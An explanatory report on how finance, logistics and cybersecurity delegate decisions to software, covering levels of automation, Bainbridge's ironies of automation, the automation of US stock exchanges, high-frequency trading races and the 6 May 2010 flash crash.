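# How finance, logistics and cybersecurity handed decisions to algorithms

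## What it means to delegate a decision, and which sectors have done it

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to choose an action from data and, in many cases, to carry it out. Three sectors adopted it early and on a large scale. In finance, programs buy and sell securities on exchanges. In logistics, the storage and movement of goods, programs reorder stock, plan delivery routes and assign tasks to warehouse workers. In cybersecurity, programs block network traffic and disconnect infected machines from the rest of a company's network. People set up and monitor these programs and are responsible for what they do, but a very large number of trades, orders and blocked connections take effect before anyone has looked at them.

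Much of this software is older and simpler than the term "artificial intelligence" suggests. Some programs follow rules that a clerk could apply by hand, but do so faster. Some solve the same mathematical problem each morning with new figures. Others were trained on past examples, and the newest use the language models behind chatbots.

A delegated decision is a decision that software makes and carries out without a person approving that instance. Suppose a fund manager tells a program to sell a holding if its price falls below $40. She has made a general decision, but the program determines when the price has fallen far enough and sends the order. She is responsible for the sale, although she did not approve that particular sale. If she changes or refuses what the program decided, that is an override.

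### From advice to action

People can delegate a decision to software by degrees. When a warehouse is running low on batteries, a program that only advises shows the buyer a forecast and suggests 400 boxes, and the buyer decides whether to order. A program that acts after approval fills in the order and waits for the buyer to confirm it. One that acts unless vetoed sends the order at six o'clock if the buyer has not cancelled it by then. One that acts alone sends the order, and the buyer learns of it afterwards from a report or when the delivery arrives.

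By the definition above, delegation starts when the human has only a veto. If the system sends an order unless the buyer objects, the order goes out without anyone's approval, even when the buyer is on holiday. The line is less clear in practice, because approval can become cursory. A buyer with 2,000 orders to approve in an eight-hour day has about fourteen seconds for each. The procedure still requires a human decision, but it is doubtful how much the buyer decides.

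*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, sets out the standard ten-level scale for these degrees, building on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Advice therefore covers levels 2 to 4, approval is level 5, the veto is level 6, and levels 7 to 10 are software acting alone.

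Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A security program may collect and analyse millions of log entries without human help but leave an analyst to decide whether to disable an account, so neither "automated" nor "not automated" describes it accurately.

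The scale describes only how people and machines divide work. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the levels predict how well people and machines will perform together, and question whether the existing experimental data can guide design in complex workplaces. The levels also don't measure how much is at stake. A program that may spend $100 without asking can sit at the same level as one that may spend $5 million, though most firms would say the second takes far more trust.

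Still, regulators now watch for movement up the scale. In *The Mills Review* for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Sheldon Mills describes financial firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. He expects the risks to shift too, from harm inside a single firm towards harm across the financial system.

### Four kinds of algorithm

How much of a decision people delegate to software is separate from how the software makes it. Trading, logistics and cyber defence use four kinds of program, which fail in different ways.

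A fixed rule is a condition and an action that a person wrote down in advance, such as the fund manager's instruction to sell below $40. Its great advantage is that anyone can read it and predict what it will do. But it will do the same thing even when its author would have wanted something else.

In optimisation, a person sets the goal and leaves the choice of action to the software. The person specifies a quantity to minimise or maximise and the limits any answer must respect, and the software searches for the best answer it can find. The usual example is route planning, where the software looks for the order of stops that minimises the distance driven while getting every parcel delivered within its promised hours. Ten stops can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion, which is too many to try them all, so the software needs a more efficient way to search. A bad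 result usually means that somebody specified the wrong goal or left out a limit, such as the driver's lunch break.

Nobody writes the rule for a learned model. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Banks use such models to screen card payments. The model takes in the amount, the shop, the time and the cardholder's habits, and puts out a probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent. To turn *p* into a decision, people supply two more numbers: the bank's loss *L* if it lets a fraud through, and the cost *C* of turning away an honest customer. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The bank does better to refuse when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a fraud costs $200 and turning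 away an honest customer costs $10, the threshold is 10/210, or just under 5%. Close to that threshold, about nineteen out of twenty refused payments are honest. The bank accepts these false positives, harmless events that software treats as harmful, because it would expect to lose more by letting the payments through.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other software. An agent told to deal with a security alert might pull the login records, look up the address the login came from, compare it with the employee's travel bookings and then disable the account. Nobody specifies these steps in advance, and the same instruction may lead to different ones tomorrow, which makes an agent more adaptable than the other kinds and harder to test.

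Real systems combine these. For example, a learned model forecasts demand for batteries, an optimiser turns the forecast into an order, and a fixed rule stops any order above a set value. When such a system buys too much, the forecast, the optimiser's goal or the cap could be at fault.

"AI" is a loose term for most of these systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the FCA, defined AI to include computer systems able to perform tasks that previously required human intelligence. That definition covers a route planner and arguably a pocket calculator. The most common type of model in the survey, at 32% of all uses, was gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, made up 10%. By the 2026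 edition, generative AI made up most of the systems that firms reported (56%), according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

### Why trading, logistics and cyber defence came early

Finance, logistics and cybersecurity all involve thousands of similar decisions, so someone can write a rule once and use it many times. A company might decide every day how many batteries to order, but it might decide on a merger only once in ten years, and no two mergers are alike.

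The facts behind these decisions also arrive in a form that a machine can read, so nobody needs to judge something like a tone of voice. An order to buy shares consists of a security, a quantity and a price. A parcel has a barcode, a weight and an address, and a network connection has a source, a destination and a packet count.

Feedback is quick, though its speed varies by sector. A trading program can compare the price it got with the target price almost at once. The results of a stock-ordering program's decisions take days or weeks to appear, when the shelf either stays stocked or goes empty. In cyber defence, a customer whom the software blocks by mistake will soon complain, but an intruder it misses has every reason to stay hidden, so mistaken blocks are easier to discover than missed intrusions.

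Speed and volume are also reasons to delegate decisions. In logistics the reason is mainly volume, since a retailer with 100,000 products in 50 warehouses has five million stock levels to monitor. In cyber defence both apply. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, reported mitigating more than 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a second. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods its target with traffic from many machines until genuine users cannot get through, and mitigating one means filtering or blocking the flood. The hourly rate agrees with the quarterly total of 18.2 million network-layer attacks in The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). Researchers at the network-monitoring firm Netscout found that every attack-for-hire service they examined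 offered a 60-second attack as its default, as reported in Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026). Such an attack is over by the time an analyst who takes a minute to open the alert has seen it. However, attacks that short were only 3.1% of those Netscout observed in the first half of 2026, so for most attacks the case for automation rests more on their number than on their brevity.

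Traders and attackers study an algorithm in order to defeat it, whereas logistics plans are upset by events such as traffic jams and changes of fashion. A fixed rule that works well in a warehouse may therefore soon stop working against an opponent who can find its threshold. In carpet-bombing, for example, an attacker spreads traffic over many addresses so that the flow to each one stays too low to trigger a defensive rule, while the total still overwhelms the network. According to Netscout, this method accounted for 4.54% of attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 3.97% a year before. The defender can block more broadly, but Help Net Security notes that this can cut off ordinary customers too.

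How much have the three sectors delegated? The available figures count very different things.

| Sector | Measure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2% of responding UK firms had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy (2026) | Firms, and only their AI agents; it leaves out trading programs of the older kinds | Lewis Silkin |
| Logistics | No figure for the sector as a whole | The evidence comes from single companies, such as Amazon and UPS | – |
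| Cybersecurity | More than 8,200 DDoS attacks mitigated an hour (third quarter of 2026) | Attacks that one company dealt with, whether or not a person took part | Cloudflare |

The table understates how much finance has delegated, and finance is not the most cautious of the three sectors. Its figure counts only firms that trust one new kind of software, so it excludes a program that sends a million orders a day under fixed rules. The sample is also small. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the survey's detailed findings generally rest on 105 full responses, and 2% of 105 is about two firms. The result also depends heavily on what "broad" means. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of the total, gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The 2%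 and 58% figures cannot both measure the same thing, probably because the Alliance counted much more as autonomy than the British survey did.

The cybersecurity figure has the opposite weakness because it counts attacks without showing how many a person reviewed, though it is hard to see how staff could have approved each one at two a second. The count also varies by company. Netscout recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide in six months, half of what Cloudflare reported for three months. Netscout also found that service providers had applied mitigation to only 23.12% of the attacks it recorded. The two companies watch different networks and probably define a single attack differently.

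Several other fields have delegated just as heavily. Banks' software accepts or declines card payments while the shopper stands at the till. Websites auction advertising space to bidding programs while a page loads. Lenders use credit scores to settle many small loan applications without a loan officer, and social networks use classifiers, models that sort posts into permitted and forbidden, to take some posts down before anyone complains. In finance, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 57% of the firms it surveyed had AI for fraud detection at pilot stage or beyond, and 54% had it for credit risk modelling. Those figures count firms that use AI for these tasks, and some of their systems may only give advice.

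### Bainbridge's ironies

Every arrangement above leaves somebody in charge of the software. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument for doubting that this person will take over when the software fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

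She starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates every task he can and leaves the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that have only their difficulty in common. He also gives the operator two new tasks, watching the automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after a long stretch of watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people retrieve best what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right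 now. In manual plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has had no time to do so. Manual takeover happens when something is wrong, so it calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

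People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm has failed. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible when the computer is used because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer thought inadequate.

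None of her evidence concerns traders, warehouse managers or security analysts, and her argument does not apply to all of them in the same way. Much depends on how quickly a failure unfolds, as she recognised. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she recommended that the system shut itself down. Where the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. A bad stock order usually leaves hours in which to cancel it, but a faulty trading program or a mistaken block across a whole network may leave less than a minute. Stopping can also do harm. A trading firm that halts its program may be left with half-finished trades, and a company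 that switches off its defences is exposed to attack.

When a fault develops slowly, an automatic controller may keep correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge called this camouflage. An ordering program that compensates for a supplier's growing delays by ordering earlier and earlier could similarly keep the buyer from noticing that the supplier is failing. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

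Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Instructors can simulate rare faults that trainees have never met, but not faults that nobody has thought of. For those, Bainbridge could recommend only general practice in solving problems. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on technology to identify where the ironies persisted.

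## Stock exchanges: from floor traders to trading programs

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at dealers' desks still arranged most financial trades (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, 2021). Today almost all trading in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies is electronic. The change took about thirty years in the United States, as people gradually gave up the decisions involved in a trade.

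### The order book

An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell a security, ranked by price and time. Each entry is a limit order, which states the security, the quantity, whether to buy or sell, and the worst price that the sender will accept. Here is a small book for an invented share:

| Order | Price | Shares | Time received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla sells | $50.03 | 800 | 10:00:02 |
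| Ben sells | $50.02 | 200 | 10:00:07 |
| Anna sells | $50.02 | 500 | 10:00:05 |
| David buys | $50.00 | 400 | 10:00:06 |
| Ewa buys | $49.99 | 600 | 10:00:01 |

Now a trader sends an order to buy 600 shares at $50.02 or less. The exchange's software finds two offers tied for the lowest price and takes the older one first. The trader gets Anna's 500 shares and 100 of Ben's, and Ben's other 100 stay in the book. If the trader had ordered 1,000 shares at that limit, she would have received 700, and her order for the other 300 would have joined the book as the best offer to buy.

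The spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, here two cents. A buyer who will not wait pays one cent more than the midpoint of $50.01, or about 2 basis points (hundredths of 1%). Depth is the quantity on offer at the best price. A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts quickly without paying much more than the midpoint.

Matching orders in this way follows a fixed rule and needs no judgement. Aquilina and colleagues guess that most computer science undergraduates could program an order book after a semester or two. Deciding which orders to send is much harder, and people kept doing it for years after computers could match orders.

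### How US exchanges automated the floor

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a trader who kept its order book, announced the best prices and often traded for his own account. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) gives the example of a fund that wanted to buy 30,000 IBM shares. The fund might hire a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time over the day, to avoid driving up the price. The broker decided for himself when to buy and how much.

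Small orders were the first to bypass floor brokers. In 1976 the NYSE began sending them electronically from brokers' offices to the specialist's post, through a system it later expanded and named SuperDOT. Floor brokers no longer chose when to ask for a price on these orders, but the specialist still decided how to fill them.

In the 1990s, electronic communication networks such as Island and Archipelago kept order books on computers and matched subscribers' orders directly, without a person at a trading post. Many of the shares they handled were listed on Nasdaq, where investors had traded with dealers. On the networks, no dealer decided whether to take the other side of a trade.

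Regulation ATS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1998, gave these networks a legal footing as "alternative trading systems". A network could register as an exchange or operate as a broker under extra conditions. Operators of the larger networks could no longer show their best prices only to their own subscribers. The regulation did not itself automate anything, but once those prices were public, a program could compare them with everyone else's.

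Decimal prices followed in 2001, cutting the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. Traders could now outbid each other by a penny, and the number of shares available at the best price fell dramatically, according to Hendershott and colleagues. A large order now met many small offers at many prices, so it became less and less practical for a person to judge each piece, though again no rule took the decision away from anyone. For the largest NYSE companies, electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) rose from about 35 a minute per stock just after the change to about 250 by the end of 2005.

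Until 2003, specialists' clerks at the NYSE entered the best prices by hand, typing from the opening bell to the close and barely keeping up. That year the exchange introduced autoquote, software that published a new best price whenever the electronic order book changed, so clerks no longer decided when to update the quote. Specialists could still publish a quote by hand and executed most trades manually, though a separate NYSE service already filled limit orders of up to 1,099 shares automatically.

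Regulation NMS, adopted by the SEC in 2005, ended most of that manual work. With some exceptions, its order protection rule bars a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying, but the rule protects only quotes that a computer can accept immediately. A specialist who paused to consider an order could therefore lose the trade to a faster market. The NYSE moved to automatic execution over the next two years, and specialists stopped deciding on each incoming order. Brokers now needed software to compare prices across all venues before sending an order. By 2021, US shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, according to Aquilina and colleagues.

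### What trading programs decide

An execution algorithm carries out a decision that a person has already made, such as to buy 30,000 shares. It splits the order into small ones and decides when and where to send each, and whether to wait in the order book for a good price or pay the spread and trade at once. Some vary the size and timing of the orders at random to hide the pattern from other traders. SEC staff (2014) distinguish these programs from high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. A fund that takes all day to build a holding it plans to keep for years is not doing high-frequency trading, even if a computer places every order.

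A market-making program offers to buy and to sell the same share so that its owner earns the spread. In the book above, a firm that bought 400 shares at $50.00 and sold them at $50.02 would make $8. The program decides how far apart to set its two prices, how many shares to offer and when to cancel. Cancelling matters most, because a standing offer gives other traders a free option to trade at its price. If news makes the share worth $50.10, they will rush to buy at $50.02 before the program can withdraw its offer. Economists use the term adverse selection for the loss from trading with people who know more or react sooner.

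Arbitrage programs look for two prices that should match but don't. The same share may cost $50.02 on one exchange while a buyer on another is offering $50.05. Or the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, may jump in Chicago while funds that track the index still trade at the old price. The program decides whether the gap is wide enough to cover its costs and whether it can reach both quotes before they change.

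A single firm may run all of these programs, and a program may switch roles within a second, posting an offer as a market maker would and then accepting another trader's offer.

### Splitting a large order over a day

Suppose a fund buying 30,000 shares at once would push up the average price it pays by 30 cents a share, an extra cost of $9,000, and that the increase per share is proportional to the size of the order. If the fund buys ten lots of 3,000 instead, and the price recovers after each, every share costs only 3 cents extra and the total extra cost is $900. In general, if buying *n* shares together adds *kn* to the price of each, then buying *N* shares in *m* equal lots costs an extra *m* × *k*(*N*/*m*)² = *kN*²/*m*, so doubling the number of lots halves the extra cost.

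That formula implies that the fund should use as many lots as it can. But trading in more lots takes longer, and the price may rise for some other reason in the meantime. Hendershott and colleagues cite two models of this problem. Dimitris Bertsimas and Andrew Lo (1998) found the split that minimises cost when the buyer must finish by a fixed time, and Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss (2000) added the risk of waiting.

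Many funds use a simpler schedule that aims at the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all the shares that changed hands that day. The program buys more in the hours when the market is usually busy, since its own orders then stand out less. An invented day might go as follows:

| Period | Usual share of the day's volume | Shares to buy | Market's average price | Price the fund paid |
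|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30–10:30 | 25% | 7,500 | $50.00 | $50.01 |
| 10:30–12:00 | 20% | 6,000 | $50.10 | $50.11 |
| 12:00–14:00 | 20% | 6,000 | $50.20 | $50.20 |
| 14:00–15:30 | 20% | 6,000 | $50.10 | $50.12 |
| 15:30–16:00 | 15% | 4,500 | $50.30 | $50.32 |

In the first hour the program might send 75 orders of 100 shares at irregular intervals. It offers $50.00 a share for each lot and waits. If nobody has sold by the time the next lot is due, it pays $50.02. The fund manager chose the share, the quantity, the deadline and the benchmark, and the program makes about 300 purchases without her approving any of them individually.

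If volume follows its usual pattern, the market's VWAP for the day is $50.125. The fund paid $50.1365 on average, so it missed the benchmark by only 1.15 cents a share, or $345. But the share stood at $50.00 when the manager gave the order, and the fund paid $4,095 more than it would have at that price. Traders call this difference implementation shortfall. A program designed to reduce it buys sooner and moves the price more, so the choice of benchmark largely determines how the program trades. A schedule based on last month's volume can also miss the day's average. If an announcement at two o'clock doubles the afternoon's trading, the program will have bought too much in the morning.

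In a 2025 survey by the trade magazine The TRADE, 74% of hedge-fund respondents used VWAP algorithms, and about 63% traded more than half of their value through algorithms of some kind (reported in Cocksedge, 2026, *Beyond the Data*).

### Whether algorithms made trading cheaper

Algorithmic trading and liquidity both grew in the early 2000s, but that does not show that one caused the other. Programs might have narrowed spreads by competing to offer better prices, or widened them by getting better at picking off outdated offers, which would force anyone who posts an offer to charge more for the risk. Traders may also have chosen to use programs where trading was already cheap.

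Hendershott and colleagues could investigate this because the NYSE introduced its autoquote software in stages. The exchange started with six large, active shares on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and brought in the rest on 27 May. Between those dates, the researchers could compare shares that had autoquote with shares that did not yet have it. Anything that affected the whole market, such as the rise in prices that spring, would affect both groups. Their sample covered 1,082 shares from December 2002 to July 2003. They could not see which orders came from computers, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded as a proxy for computer trading. In the most active fifth of shares, message traffic rose by about half as autoquote was introduced.

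Trading shares of large companies became cheaper. For the largest fifth, the quoted half-spread (the distance from the midpoint to the best price on display) fell by 0.50 basis points, compared with an average of 5.31. The effective half-spread, which uses actual trade prices, fell by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. For smaller companies, the main test found no reliable effect. Most of them got autoquote on the last day, when almost no shares were left for comparison, so the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. In the published article, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) kept the conclusion that algorithmic trading improves liquidity, especially for large companies' shares.

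Depth fell along with the spread, so fewer shares were on offer at the better price. The 2008 version estimates that depth fell about 4% for every 10% fall in the spread. It argues that even a large buyer pays less overall, since she pays less on 96% of her order and probably only a cent or so more on the rest. It also shows that earnings per trade rose for firms posting offers. These firms lost much less to better-informed traders, probably because their programs cancelled outdated offers in time, and they kept part of the saving. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to push those earnings down, and suggest that at first few firms had algorithms good enough to compete.

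The staggered start makes this much better evidence than two trends rising together, but autoquote also gave human traders fresher prices, which alone could have narrowed spreads a little. The paper argues that people alone could hardly have sent so many more messages. The increase in messages shows that algorithms responded to autoquote, but not that they produced all of the improvement. The NYSE also chose the early shares partly because their specialists were open to new technology.

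The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse, a common worry since the crash of 6 May 2010. However, *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* notes that the mechanisms for trading US shares worked very well through the financial crisis, when computerised trading was already widespread.

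### Races that last millionths of a second

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that the design of modern exchanges makes firms waste money on speed. An exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. When the Chicago futures price jumps, every fast firm sees it at almost the same moment. The market maker whose offer is now out of date sends a message to cancel it, and the others send orders to buy. One message arrives first even if all the firms have identical equipment, and its sender profits from information that everyone had.

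Suppose that in their model *N* equally fast firms compete, outdated offers are worth *P* a day to whoever wins the races, and a market maker earns *R* a day in spreads from ordinary investors. The market maker loses the race (*N* − 1)/*N* of the time, so it makes *R* − *P*(*N* − 1)/*N* a day. A firm that only chases outdated offers makes *P*/*N*. Firms will keep making markets only if that pays as well as chasing, which requires *R* = *P*. Investors therefore pay the whole value of the races through wider spreads, however many firms compete. Faster equipment does not reduce *P*, but it helps a firm win more often until the others catch up, so firms keep buying microwave links and renting space next to the exchange's computers.

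The proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price, so an order gains no advantage by arriving a microsecond earlier. Algorithms would still trade, but they would compete on price instead of speed.

Ordinary market data record only the winner of a race, so they can't be used to measure the size of the problem. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies. These included rejections of orders that arrived after the shares had gone and of cancellations that came too late. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same instant, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

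Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had an average of 537 such races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's and overtook it inside the exchange's systems. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. A typical race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later.

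Together, these small sums cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or 50p on £10,000. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. They put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The global figure is the weakest because they extrapolated it from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The published article, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), reports the same frequency and speed of races.

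Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that spreads fell as computers took over. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall, but they add that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The reply is a good argument against bringing back floor brokers, but it doesn't answer the case for batch auctions, which compares today's exchanges with better-designed electronic ones. An investor can pay much less than in 1995 and still pay about 20% more than necessary (a cost that could fall by 17% is about 20% above what it would fall to). The difference is tiny for a household saving for retirement, as the three economists say, but not for a pension fund that trades billions.

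Some trading has since moved in the direction they wanted. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) examined EU share trading from 2022 to 2025, and Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that continuous trading on open order books lost ground to methods including frequent batch auctions, closing auctions and trading directly with dealers.

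### How much trading is algorithmic

The share of trading that algorithms handle depends on the definition of algorithmic trading. EU law defines it as trading in which a computer sets at least some features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not qualify. High-frequency trading is a narrower category that also requires very fast connections and many messages, on average at least two a second in one security or four a second across a venue.

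| Market | Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | No official share | Regulators had not defined high-frequency trading as of 2016 | Congressional Research Service |
| EU shares | About 60% (2018–2019) | High-frequency trading only, on exchanges and similar venues | ESMA |
| Indian shares | About 54% (end of February 2025) | Value of algorithmic trades in the National Stock Exchange's cash market | Business Standard |
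| EU derivatives, including futures | About 30% (last quarter of 2019) | Trades by all algorithms, high-frequency or not | ESMA |

The European figures come from ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020), which uses data from 52 venues in 24 countries. They are old and leave out trades made away from those venues. The low figure for derivatives is also misleading on its own. Algorithmic firms, mostly high-frequency ones, entered the majority of orders in those markets, but most never led to a trade. ESMA thinks this is because market makers constantly renew their quotes.

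An earlier ESMA study shows that estimates of high-frequency trading depend heavily on the method used. The study examined 100 shares in nine countries in May 2013, as the law firm CMS summarises in *ESMA* (2014). High-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded when ESMA counted only firms known for it, and 43% when ESMA counted anyone whose orders lasted a very short time. Investment banks made up about half of the 43%.

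In India, people still did most of the cash trading on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) until 2023–24, according to NSE data cited in Business Standard's *Trading with machine*. The NSE defines automated trading as software that generates orders and sends them to the exchange once set conditions hold, without manual entry. *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) attributes a record 43.4% of cash turnover in May 2026 to co-location, the placing of traders' computers inside the exchange's data centre. That figure leaves out algorithms that run elsewhere, so it does not mean that the algorithmic share has fallen since 2025. Mampatta (2026), in *On the way out?*, reports that the share of the exchange's cash turnover handled by dealer-operated systems fell from more than 60% in the 2015 financial year to about 25% in 2026.

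US futures regulators hold records detailed enough to identify fast traders. Coughlan and Orlov (2022), economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, used such records for 2012 to 2021 to study how high-frequency traders affect market quality. High-frequency traders are only one kind of algorithmic trader, so even an exact count of them would understate software's share of futures trading.

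Higher and more precise figures circulate widely, but none is reliable enough to fill the gap in the table. Cocksedge gives 60–73% for US shares, 40–50% for European shares and more than 70% for futures, and attributes them to estimates by JP Morgan and Bloomberg in a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements. That survey covers currencies and privately negotiated derivatives, not share trading, so the figures cannot be traced any further. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) repeats similar figures, about 55% for US shares and 40% for European ones, but presents them as estimates rather than a regulator's count.

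## The crash of 6 May 2010 and the trading halts that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. The episode became known as the flash crash. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC published the official reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the report's summary, which gives most of the timings and quantities below.

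### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on the electronic market run by CME Group, a Chicago exchange operator. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets since the morning, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

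| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. High-frequency traders, who have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7% |
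| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The company was selling futures to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm rather than asking a dealer to handle the sale or entering the orders by hand. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The company had made a sale of the same size in the previous year, using manual orders and several algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes for this sale.

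High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts but would not hold them for long. When too few other buyers appeared, these traders rapidly sold the contracts to each other, which the official report calls a "hot-potato" effect. By 2:45:28, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

CME's software imposed the five-second pause under a fixed rule, which stopped trading when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, or a little over half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to notice a halt, so most of the new buy orders probably came from programs too.

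### How a volume target fed on itself

A volume target is sensible on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means that many investors are willing to buy. A program set to sell 9% of volume sells 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 trade, and 3,600 when 40,000 trade. It sells the same amount whether pension funds are buying the extra 30,000 contracts to keep or other programs are selling them to one another.

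The program's own sales also count towards the volume. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute and that each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times, counting the first sale, before somebody keeps it. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + *hS*) in the next. With *h* = 8, its sales rise from 900 to 1,548 to 2,015 and level off at about 3,200. If *h* is above 1/0.09, or about 11, they never level off. Real traders do not pass on every contract the same number of times, but the example shows how a program that sells a fixed percentage of volume can sell faster and faster even when no new investor has arrived to buy.

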